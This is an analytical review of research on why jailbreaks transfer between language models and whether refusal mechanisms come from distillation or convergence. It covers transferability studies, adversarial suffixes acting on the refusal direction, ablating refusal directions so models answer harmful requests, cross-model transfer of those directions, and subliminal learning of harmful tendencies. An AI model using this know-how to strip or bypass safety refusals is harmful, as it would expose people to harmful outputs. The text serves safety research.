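Vicuna's jailbreaks can't show what training on ChatGPT's answers did, because Vicuna differs from other open models in too many other ways. A better test is to train one model on another's answers and compare how well jailbreaks transfer between the two before and after. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) did this with open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They kept the teacher's refusals out of the training data, so the student could learn only from the teacher's harmless answers. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

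### Measuring how similar two models are

The researchers suspected that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents a prompt. If so, two models that represent prompts similarly should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Testing this requires a way to measure how similar representations are between models of different sizes, whose activations are lists of different lengths.

Angell and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour measure. Each model reads the same 10,000 harmless instructions, and the researchers record its activations at the last token of each prompt, about 80% of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they then find the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity of models $A$ and $B$ is

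$$m(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

where $G_A$ is the set of all pairs of a prompt and one of its neighbours in model $A$. The measure divides the number of neighbours that the two models share by the number that appear in either. It equals 1 if the models agree on every neighbour.

Suppose two models share $s$ of a prompt's 100 neighbours. Between them they have $200 - s$ different neighbours, so

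$$m = \frac{s}{200-s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s = \frac{200\,m}{1+m}$$

If the overlap is the same for every prompt, a similarity of 0.28 means the two models share about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, and 0.42 means they share about 59. If the neighbours were random, the models would share about one in 100 and the similarity would be about 0.005, so even 0.28 is far above chance.

The researchers used harmless prompts because two models might look similar on harmful ones only because both are about to refuse. But they picked the layer that best predicted transfer, which may make the link between similarity and transfer look somewhat stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

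### Transfer among 20 open models

In the first part of the study, the researchers tested 20 chat models without training them further. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 0 for safe or irrelevant to 1 for fully harmful and helpful.

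A jailbreak's strength on a model is its average score over the ten replies, and its success is the highest of the ten scores. A jailbreak that gets one perfect harmful answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both 0 and 1, so testing with a single reply could have recorded the same jailbreak as a complete failure or a complete success.

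Twenty models make 380 ordered pairs of a source and a target. For each pair, Angell and colleagues calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted whether its success on the target would reach 0.5. The statistic they used, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source doesn't help predict success on the target, and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly. The values ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9. Some pairs of dissimilar models had high values, but no pair of highly similar models had a low one.

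This result is about how predictable transfer is, which can differ from how often it happens. A target vulnerable to only one jailbreak in a hundred can still have an AUROC of 1 if that jailbreak was also the strongest on the source.

The 380 pairs also provide only 190 distinct data points, because the researchers averaged the two directions of transfer and similarity is the same in both. By a count of the models, 57 of these points compare two models from the same family. Such models share much of their training data and safety training, which could give them both similar representations and similar weaknesses. The researchers report a tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion parameters and interpret it as a sign that the pattern strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and they form just 15 distinct pairs.

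*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* also reports that jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character transferred far more often than those that disguise the request in a cipher. The paper's explanation is that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, whereas ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. A simpler possible explanation is that some models can't read the cipher, and so can't give a harmful answer to the request, however similar their safety training is to another model's.

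### Training on the teacher's harmless answers

Angell and colleagues distilled three teacher models into students from other model families. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B.

Each teacher answered the 52,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the student trained on the answers once. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers added 5,120 examples of the student's own refusals, ten for each of 512 harmful requests. These examples made up about 9% of the training data. The teachers never received a harmful request during this process.

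All three students became more similar to their teachers. The similarity between Gemma and its Qwen student rose the most, from 0.28 to 0.42, while the other two pairs gained between 0.10 and 0.12. Similarity rose mostly early in training and then levelled off. These are large increases, given that few pairs in the first part of the study had a similarity above 0.5. They may be smaller on other prompts, though, because the training instructions and the prompts used to measure similarity both came from Alpaca.

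Distilling an 8B Llama model into a 3B one had almost no effect on their similarity. The researchers suggest that a model's capacity limits how closely it can match another. They also note that small models in a family are often distilled from larger ones or trained on the same data, so the two Llamas may already have been about as similar as they could get.

To measure transfer, the researchers took the jailbreaks that were strong on the student and averaged their success on the teacher:

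$$T(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_\tau|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{A}_\tau} \delta(p, \text{teacher}), \qquad \mathcal{A}_\tau = \{p : \mu(p, \text{student}) \ge \tau\}$$

Here $\mu$ is a jailbreak's strength, $\delta$ is its success, and $\tau$ is the strength required for a jailbreak to count. For the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, transfer rose in all three pairs at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The researchers also ran an automated attack on each student before and after distillation. The jailbreaks found after distillation transferred better to the teachers at every threshold.

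### Why transfer rose although the teacher stayed the same

Distillation didn't change the teacher's weights, so each of the 10,329 prompts worked as well on the teacher afterward as before, apart from random variation between replies. Transfer can only have risen because different jailbreaks now counted as strong on the student.

For example, suppose that 40 jailbreaks are strong on the student before distillation and 14 of them work on the teacher, a transfer rate of 35%. After distillation, 30 are strong on the student and 15 of them work on the teacher, a rate of 50%. A jailbreak that is strong on the student is now more likely to work on the teacher, but mostly because the student now resists jailbreaks that never worked on the teacher.

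Transfer to the teacher could have risen for two reasons. The student might have become more like its teacher, as the researchers believe. Or the 5,120 refusals might have made the student harder to jailbreak in general. Only the most powerful jailbreaks would then still work on it, and those tend to work on many models, so transfer would rise even if the student had learned nothing specific from the teacher's answers. The same problem affects the automated attack, since a more resistant student may force the attack to find more general jailbreaks.

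Training the student on a different teacher's answers would help decide between these possibilities. If Qwen 2.5 14B were trained on Llama's answers, with the same added refusals, and its jailbreaks then transferred to Gemma just as well, the improvement would have little to do with Gemma's answers. The 2025 experiment did not include this control. It also had no student trained on its own answers, which would have shown the effect of the extra training alone. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three pairs, with one pass through the data and one choice of training settings.

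The paper's claim about cause became more modest between versions. The 2025 version said that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer, while the abstract of the 2026 version says that increasing similarity through distillation "systematically increases transfer". The later wording fits the evidence better, because the training caused transfer to rise but changed many things about the student besides its similarity to the teacher. Transfer also didn't follow the same course as similarity during training. The researchers suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. That may be right, but it also means that their measure of similarity doesn't fully account for the change in transfer.

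### Support for both explanations

If the result holds up, distillation could explain similar behavior even when the training data contains none of the teacher's refusals. A model trained on Claude's coding answers, few of which are refusals, could still share some of Claude's vulnerabilities. The result also makes the Vicuna conjecture more plausible, since one doubt about it was whether ordinary conversations could teach a model anything about how its teacher responds to jailbreaks.

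Training on another model's harmless answers can explain shared jailbreaks, but it explains much less well why two models refuse in the same words, because the only refusals in the students' training data in this experiment were their own. Meade and colleagues found nearly the reverse: their student refused almost as reliably as Llama 2 7B Chat, but the student's jailbreaks failed on Llama. Refusing the same requests and having the same vulnerabilities are therefore at least partly separate, and evidence that a model inherited one is weak evidence that it inherited the other.

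Angell and colleagues see their result as support for the convergence explanation. They connect it to the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on similar representations of the world. If that is true, and similar representations lead to shared vulnerabilities, jailbreaks should transfer even between models that were never trained on each other's outputs.

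The experiment supports the second step of this argument, from similar representations to shared vulnerabilities. It can't support the first step, because the researchers produced the extra similarity through distillation. Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B already shared about 44 of every 100 neighbours before the distillation. Convergence might explain that overlap, but so might web pages that both companies used, or ChatGPT's answers in both models' training data.

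Every target in the study was also an open model. Outsiders could feasibly repeat part of the experiment with a closed teacher. They could collect a closed model's harmless answers, much as Zhang and colleagues collected o1-mini's answers to harmful prompts, train a student on them, and test whether the student's jailbreaks then worked better on the closed model. This would measure the change in transfer if the service's filters didn't block the attempts, but not the change in similarity, because outsiders can't see the closed model's activations.

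### How suffixes act on the refusal direction

Similarity on harmless prompts is a broad property of two models and doesn't show what a successful jailbreak changes inside them. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied these changes in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, using suffixes like those of Zou and colleagues. They examined whether a suffix's effect on the refusal direction predicts its success on new requests and new models.

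For each combination of a request and a suffix, they measured how far the request's activations extended along the refusal direction before adding the suffix. They then measured how far the suffix pushed the activations back:

$$\text{push} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{request}} \cdot \mathbf{r} \;-\; \mathbf{a}_{\text{request + suffix}} \cdot \mathbf{r}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the refusal direction and each $\mathbf{a}$ is the model's activation at the end of the prompt. A positive push means the suffix moved the model away from refusing. The sideways shift is the size of the change in all other directions.

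The study covered four open chat models and 100 harmful requests. The researchers generated 10,000 suffixes for each of the two smallest models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, and used 100 existing suffixes for Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B Chat. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each quantity changes the odds that a suffix works when the other quantities stay at their averages.

| Where suffixes were found and tested | Request's alignment with refusal | Push away from refusal | Sideways shift |
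|---|---|---|---|
| Within Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.43 | 2.46 | 0.17 |
| Within Vicuna 13B | −1.37 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| Within Llama 2 7B Chat | −0.22* | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Within Llama 3.2 1B | −0.30 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| From Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.43 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| From Qwen 2.5 3B to Llama 3.2 1B | −0.12* | −0.12* | 0.63* |

*Change in the log-odds of success when each quantity rises by one standard deviation, from Ball and colleagues. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.*

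Within each model, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work. The same was true of suffixes found on Llama 3.2 and tested on Qwen, where a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about three. For an otherwise average combination, that raises the chance of success from about 0.5% to 1.6%.

None of the three quantities had a significant effect in the other direction, from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues say this is because so few suffixes transferred that there was too little variation to analyse. They describe Llama 3.2 as the better-aligned model, so a suffix that works on it may need to be more powerful than one that works on Qwen. The similarity measure used by Angell and colleagues is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this kind of asymmetry.

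Some estimates depend on how the analysis is set up. For Vicuna, push has a coefficient of 1.12 in the table but −0.05 when it is the only predictor in the regression. When the researchers changed the attack to favour a larger push, its success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. This is some evidence that push helps cause success, but they tested it only within one model.

Meta and Alibaba built Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 separately, and neither model is a known student of the other. A suffix that moves both away from refusing therefore fits the convergence explanation reasonably well. But Ball and colleagues did not compare the two models' refusal directions, and a suffix could push both models away from refusing even if their mechanisms were quite different. The study also didn't cover distillation. A follow-up could connect the two studies by testing whether a suffix's push on a student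 better predicts its push on the teacher after distillation.

### Subliminal learning and a common base

A model can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted lists and fine-tuned another copy of the model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Fine-tuning on numbers written by a model with harmful tendencies also passed on some of those tendencies.

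The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and the paper gives a mathematical reason for this. Suppose that the teacher and student start with identical weights and that the teacher then acquires a trait through a small change in its weights, $\mathbf{d}_T$. Let $J$ describe how the model's output on some prompt responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output on that prompt changes by about $J\mathbf{d}_T$. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's new output, its weights move in the direction $J^\top J\,\mathbf{d}_T$. Comparing this with the teacher's change gives

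$$(J^\top J\,\mathbf{d}_T)\cdot \mathbf{d}_T = \lVert J\,\mathbf{d}_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$ and the result can be negative. The argument covers only one small step, but it shows why lists of numbers could pass a trait between copies of a model but not to an unrelated one.

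In the distillation results of Angell and colleagues, similarity rose between families and barely changed within one. This looks like the opposite pattern, but models in the same family can have different bases. An 8B and a 3B Llama have different numbers of weights, so they can't have started out identical. The training data also differed. A model that doesn't share the teacher's weights can learn almost nothing from lists of numbers, while any language model can learn from 52,000 answers in ordinary English.

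A shared base model can also make jailbreaks transfer, even without a shared teacher. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained small classifiers on the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat to predict which jailbreaks would work on models that developers had fine-tuned from it. Using activations from roughly the 15th layer onwards, the classifiers were right about 75% of the time or more for a fine-tuned model not used to train them. So if jailbreaks transfer between two students of ChatGPT that both started as Llama models, the cause may be their shared base, and researchers would need students with different bases to isolate ChatGPT's effect.

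Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain much of the resemblance between open models and closed ones such as Claude. Outsiders who train on Claude's answers can't start from Claude's base model, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. But a company that distils its own closed model into an open one could use the same base for both, and traits might then pass through data that contains no sign of them.

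## Evidence that refusal mechanisms converge without a common teacher

Researchers who have studied the internals of models from rival companies have mostly found similar refusal mechanisms. If open and closed models refused alike only because one learned from the other, models with no common teacher or base model should refuse by different mechanisms. How strongly the finding supports the convergence explanation depends on how independent the models were, since rival companies often train on the same web pages.

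### One direction in five model families

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models from five families: Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The companies used different methods to teach them to refuse. Qwen and Yi learned from example answers, while Gemma and the Llama models also learned from judgements about which of two answers is better.

In all five families, models refused less when the researchers removed the refusal direction by subtracting the part of every activation that lay along it. When the researchers added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. For six of the models, the researchers also measured how often each gave harmful answers to 159 HarmBench requests.

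| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

*Share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, from Arditi and colleagues. The first two columns use each model's default system prompt.*

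Without a system prompt, Llama 2 and Qwen models behave much alike after losing their refusal directions. With one, Llama 2 still resists most harmful requests, but Qwen doesn't. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety rules and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests led the researchers to suspect that the two families also respond differently to such instructions. Llama 2 therefore seems to have a second way of resisting harmful requests that Qwen lacks.

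Of the five model families, Llama 2 is the best evidence for convergence, because its refusal direction works much like Qwen's even though its training isn't known to have included any text from ChatGPT. The models in the other four families came out between August 2023 and April 2024, late enough for their training text to include ChatGPT's refusals.

Arditi and colleagues showed that each model they studied has a direction that controls refusal. They did not compare these directions between models, so they did not show that the models all have the same one.

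### Where removing the direction increased refusals

A later attempt reproduced only part of this result. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) computed refusal directions for five newer models, using harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Removing the direction made three models refuse less and two refuse more.

| Model | Refused before | Direction removed | Random direction removed | Disruption score |
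|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 68% | 33% | 69% | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 33% | 47% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69% | 62% | 69% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 94% | 78% | 1.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% | 100% | 68% | 11.34 |

*Share of harmful requests refused, from Gupta and colleagues. Gemma's 100% comes from a modified form of removal, because the ordinary form garbled too many replies to score.*

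Removing a random direction changed almost nothing, so the increases in Qwen and Gemma had something to do with the directions the researchers chose. The last column, which measures how much removing the direction changes a model's next-word predictions on harmless prompts, suggests an explanation. Arditi and colleagues accepted a direction only if this score was below 0.1, and only Command R's direction passes.

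The two teams also chose their directions differently. Gupta and colleagues used the layer where harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart, which in every model was more than 80% of the way through, whereas the other team kept the candidate that best controlled refusal. A direction chosen by how far apart the prompts are may carry a lot of information unrelated to refusal, so removing it could disrupt the model unpredictably. Four of the 21 layers Gupta and colleagues considered for Qwen passed the check, so a better direction may exist for that model, but none passed for Gemma or Mistral.

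The result is good evidence against the claim that one easily found direction governs refusal in every model, but weak evidence that Qwen and Gemma refuse by a mechanism of their own. When the models had tools, such as one for placing a trade, a weaker activation along the direction predicted an unsafe action in all five, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86, so the direction was informative about harm even in the models where removing it backfired.

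### Models of the same world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason to expect separately trained models to resemble each other. Text and images both come from one world, they argued, so models that learn to predict either should come to represent that world in similar ways as they improve. A model that has to perform many tasks needs a representation that suits all of them. Few representations do, and larger models are more likely to find one.

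"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reported, as evidence of convergence, that better language models organized concepts more like vision models did. The similarity was still low, at most about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and the paper left open whether that was a lot or a little. The finding was also only a correlation.

The hypothesis could explain why all models represent harm, but not why they refuse, because no fact about the world makes a model adopt a policy of refusing.

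Recognizing harm doesn't always lead a model to refuse. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, examined Codestral Mamba, a coding model with little safety training. A simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly using the model's activations, but the model rarely refused anything. Strengthening the difference between the two kinds of prompt in those activations never made it refuse, and eventually garbled its output. If models converge without a common teacher, they probably converge on recognizing harm rather than on refusing.

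### Refusals that follow from a model's beliefs

Companies could arrive at similar refusal boundaries without copying if they train their models to hold similar values and the refusals follow from those values. In *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training* (2025), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn tested whether refusals follow from values.

To keep out refusals learned from chatbot conversations on the web, 1a3orn chose values that chatbots don't normally have, first those of a strict Catholic and then those of an invented religion.

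For the Catholic version, 1a3orn fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Mistral base model on 6,000 examples. Ordinary questions and answers made up 45% of them, and another 45% were answers from a Catholic point of view, such as an explanation of why God created the world. None of the Catholic answers was a refusal. The remaining 10% were refusals for non-moral reasons, such as the question being gibberish or needing live information.

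The model then refused 80% of about 40 requests that would offend Catholic teaching, such as one for arguments that contraception has improved the world. It refused only 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated. One of those was a request to defend communism, which the Catholic Church opposes. 1a3orn reports that the effect also appeared with the invented religion, which the model could not have learned about from the web.

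Without examples of non-moral refusals, the model refused only about 17% of the offensive requests and avoided properly answering another 17%. It often stated its disapproval and then helped anyway. Beliefs alone led to some refusals, but the model refused reliably only after seeing examples of refusing for non-moral reasons.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, computed two internal directions in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, one for refusing because the model doesn't know the answer and one for refusing on safety grounds. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. If the two kinds of refusal share that much, training a model on one could well make the other easier.

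The Catholic model got its refusal wording from DeepSeek V3, which wrote all of its training answers. These included non-moral refusals, one of which explained that "obeying the command would require" access to live information. When the Catholic model declined to argue for abortion, it similarly wrote that obeying would require advocating a morally evil act, although no training example had shown it a refusal of that kind.

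This is the clearest case in which a model's refusal boundary did not come from copying refusals. But it is limited as evidence for convergence because the values came from a teacher's text, an unreliable judge model scored the replies, and 1a3orn did not examine the model's internals. The base model may also have learned its readiness to refuse from chatbot text on the web, even if this particular boundary could not have come from there.

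### A recipe for refusal that works in other models

If separately trained models share a mechanism, researchers should be able to describe it in one model and find it in another from the description. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* reports doing this for eight pairs of models. The method describes a model's refusal direction as a mixture of 20 concepts, including mathematics, legal jargon and deception. Each concept has its own direction in each model, which is the average difference between prompts that involve the concept and prompts that don't. The idea is that the same mixture gives the refusal direction in both models:

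$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{source}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i\,\mathbf{a}_i^{\text{source}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{r}_{\text{target}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i\,\mathbf{a}_i^{\text{target}}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and the weights $w_i$ come only from the source model.

| Source | Target | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Ministral 3 14B | 98% | 2% |
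| Qwen3-VL-8B | Ministral 3 3B | 95% | 14% |
| Ministral 3 3B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-VL-2B | 92% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | "GPT-OSS-20B" | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-4.6V | 97% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | Ministral 3 14B | 98% | 0% |

*Share of harmful requests that the target refused before and after weakening the reconstructed direction, from Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs. The last two pairs are within one family.*

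The controls rule out general damage to the model as the cause of the drop in refusals. For the second pair in the table, the real mixture lowered refusals by 81 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for a random direction and 5.6 with mismatched layers. The mixture for mathematics, an unrelated concept, raised refusals by 1.2 points. The real mixture barely changed the target's scores on mathematics problems.

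A more serious problem is that some concepts listed in the paper's appendix use harmful prompts or refusals, although the paper claims to use none from the target model. One concept contrasts complying with refusing, another uses boilerplate refusals, and the "deception" concept contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones. That last contrast is almost the definition of a refusal direction, and deception is among the most heavily weighted concepts in the mixture. The method may therefore have partly rediscovered each target's own refusal direction. Repeating the experiment without those concepts would show how much the transfer depends on them.

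Two other details are reasons for caution. The paper reports sampling 300 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, which has only 100. It also describes "GPT-OSS-20B" as an anonymized internal research model but cites OpenAI's public model of that name.

The models also weren't clearly independent. All of the publicly known ones are recent enough for their pretraining text to contain years of chatbot conversations. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and Z.AI, which makes GLM, are both on the US government's list of companies that allegedly distilled American models. A mixture that carries over from Qwen to GLM could reflect convergence, or it could reflect both companies training on the outputs of the same closed models.

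### Each model has its own coordinates

A result from Xu and Sheng (2026) seems to contradict any shared mechanism. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, they use refusal directions to identify which model another was made from. They averaged each model's direction over most of its layers. Among eight separately trained models, the cosine similarities between these averages ranged from −0.018 to 0.031. The averages for modified versions of a model stayed close to the original's, and they identified the right family for all 76 versions tested.

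A similarity near zero sounds as if the models refuse in unrelated ways, but it would appear even if they refused in exactly the same way. Training starts from random weights, so what the first or the thousandth number in an activation stands for is an accident of each training run. Suppose that model B's activation for every prompt is a rotated copy of model A's:

$$\mathbf{x}_B = R\,\mathbf{x}_A \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{r}_B = R\,\mathbf{r}_A$$

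where $R$ is a rotation. Every distance between prompts is the same in both models, so they would score a perfect 1 on the nearest-neighbour measure that Angell and colleagues used. But the two refusal directions can point anywhere relative to each other. If activations had only two numbers, A's direction might be $(1, 0)$ and B's $(0, 1)$. Their cosine similarity would be 0, although a quarter turn makes the models identical.

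In thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. For lists of 4,096 numbers, a common length in models of this size, the average size of the cosine similarity between random directions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \cdot 4096}} \approx 0.012$$

The average across the 28 model pairs that Xu and Sheng report is 0.012. Even Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which come from the same company, score only 0.007. These numbers show that the models have different coordinates, but not whether their refusal mechanisms match.

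The fingerprints don't reveal a common teacher either. The vector of R1's 8B Llama student still had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.63 with those of four other Llama 3.1 descendants that had not been pruned. A model's vector seems to depend more on its starting weights than on its later training text. The vectors of R1's Qwen and Llama students would presumably look unrelated, whatever the two had learned from R1.

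The vectors capture more than refusal, since two Llama 3 models still scored 0.47 and 0.50 after other people had deliberately removed their refusals. Much of the fingerprint probably reflects how a model represents harm, which remains when the refusals are gone.

### From a transformer to a state-space model

To compare mechanisms across models, researchers therefore have to align the models' coordinates first. Bosco and Srinivasan did this for models with different architectures. Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, which use a process called attention to draw on earlier words. A state-space model reads the text in order without attention, keeping a running summary that it updates at each word.

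They ran a source model and a target model on the same harmful and harmless prompts and searched for the rotation that best matched one set of activations to the other:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert R\,X_{\text{source}} - X_{\text{target}} \rVert$$

The columns of each $X$ are a model's activations, and the condition $R^\top R = I$ lets the mapping rotate the whole space but not stretch it. A more flexible mapping could have turned almost any direction into a refusal direction. In a test of one such mapping, even random source directions reached a similarity of up to 0.515 to the target's refusal direction.

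Before the rotation, the source's and target's refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.01. Afterwards, the similarity was 0.998 for Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. The researchers then removed the rotated direction from the target and counted how many harmful requests the target answered.

| Target | Source | Unmodified | Rotated direction removed | Random direction removed |
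|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral 7B | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space part | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention part | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

*Share of harmful requests answered, from Bosco and Srinivasan. RWKV-6 is a recurrent model without attention, and Zamba2 combines a state-space model with attention.*

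Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction raised the rate to 41.5%, so a direction taken from Llama or Mistral worked about as well. The RWKV-6 result is less convincing because it already answered a third of the requests with a random direction.

The near-perfect similarity after rotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted the rotation to harmful and harmless prompts. If both models separate these two groups, a rotation that matches the models' activations will tend to align the difference between the groups in one model with the same difference in the other, even if the models differ greatly in other ways.

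In one of two further checks, the rotation was fitted to mismatched prompts, and a harm classifier carried over from the source model did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.33. A stricter check would pair each harmful prompt with a different harmful prompt, and each harmless prompt with a different harmless one. If the classifier still worked, the match would depend only on both models separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

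The second, more persuasive check left out one category of harm at a time, fitted the rotation on the other seven, and tested the borrowed classifier on the missing one. The borrowed classifier did worse on the same categories as the target's own classifier. On discrimination, the hardest category, the target's own classifier scored 0.78 and the borrowed one 0.75. Transformers and state-space models therefore seem to share more than a crude division between harmful and harmless.

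### Different architectures, overlapping training data

These results make it unlikely that the refusal direction is a by-product of attention. They don't show that the models acquired it separately, because models with different architectures can be trained on the same text.

Judging by their developers' descriptions, the models share a good deal of training text. TII trained Falcon-Mamba mainly on RefinedWeb, its filtered version of the Common Crawl archive. Zyphra trained Zamba2 largely on other filtered versions of the same archive. Meta and Mistral don't publish lists of the pages they used, but both trained on large amounts of public web text, and much of it is probably the same.

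Bosco and Srinivasan also repeated their tests on Falcon3-Mamba, which they describe as a second, independently trained state-space model. But TII made it by training Falcon-Mamba on another 1.5 trillion tokens, so this result is closer to a repeat of the first than to independent confirmation.

RWKV-6 is the least independent of the models. The tested version belongs to the "World" series, whose developer listed all the ChatGPT data he could find among its training data. Llama 3.1's pretraining text could also have included ChatGPT's refusals, so both models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's outputs, despite their very different architectures.

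## Experiments that could separate distillation from convergence

Existing open models differ from one another in so many ways that it is hard to tell which of their similarities to closed models came from distillation. Researchers could learn more by training models themselves and changing one thing at a time. The table describes four such experiments and a statistical comparison of existing models.

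| Experiment | Prediction if the cause is distillation | Prediction if the cause is convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher swap: train copies of one base model on answers from different closed models or from people | Each student resembles its own teacher most | All the students resemble each closed model about equally |
| Refusal replacement: remove the teacher's refusals from the training data, or have people write new ones | The resemblance shrinks | The resemblance barely changes |
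| Pre-ChatGPT model: pretrain only on text from before November 2022 and have people teach the model to refuse | It resembles closed models less than other open models do | It resembles them about as much |
| Planted rule: give a teacher an arbitrary refusal rule and look for it in students | Students follow the rule | Students don't follow the rule |
| Regression: compare existing pairs of open and closed models | Resemblance rises with exposure | Exposure makes little difference |

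In each case, researchers should measure wording, refusal boundary and shared jailbreaks separately.

### Swapping the teacher

The researchers collect answers to the same prompts from closed model A, closed model B, and paid human writers. They train a separate copy of the base model on each set of answers, with identical settings. They then search for jailbreaks on each trained copy in the same way and try every jailbreak they find on both closed models.

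Let $T(X,Y)$ be the transfer rate from the student of $X$ to closed model $Y$. The teacher-specific part of transfer is

$$D = \frac{T(A,A) - T(B,A) + T(B,B) - T(A,B)}{2}$$

Here is an example with invented rates:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks found on the student of A | 50% | 30% |
| Jailbreaks found on the student of B | 38% | 41% |

The result is $(50 - 38 + 41 - 30)/2 = 11.5$ percentage points. Looking only at the student of A would suggest an advantage of 20 points on its own teacher, but some of that arises because A is easier to jailbreak. To see how the formula removes this, suppose that each rate is a sum:

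$$T(X,Y) = m + s_X + v_Y + d_X\,\mathbb{1}[X = Y]$$

Here $m$ is a common level, $s_X$ is how well jailbreaks from the student of $X$ transfer in general, $v_Y$ is how vulnerable $Y$ is, and $d_X$ is the extra transfer from a student to its own teacher. Substituting this into the formula leaves only $(d_A + d_B)/2$.

The sum is a poor approximation when nearly every suffix fails on a target. If B behaved like Claude 2, on which almost no suffix worked, $T(B,B)$ and $T(A,B)$ would both be near zero, and $D$ would be about half of A's effect.

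A low $D$ doesn't prove convergence, because A and B might both have trained on ChatGPT's text, and their students would then share whatever came from it. The student trained on people's answers provides a baseline. Suppose, again with an invented number, that its jailbreaks worked on A 33% of the time. Then 33 of the 50 percentage points for A's own student would occur without any chatbot's answers in fine-tuning. Training on any closed model's answers would add 5 points, and training on A's answers in particular would add the other 12.

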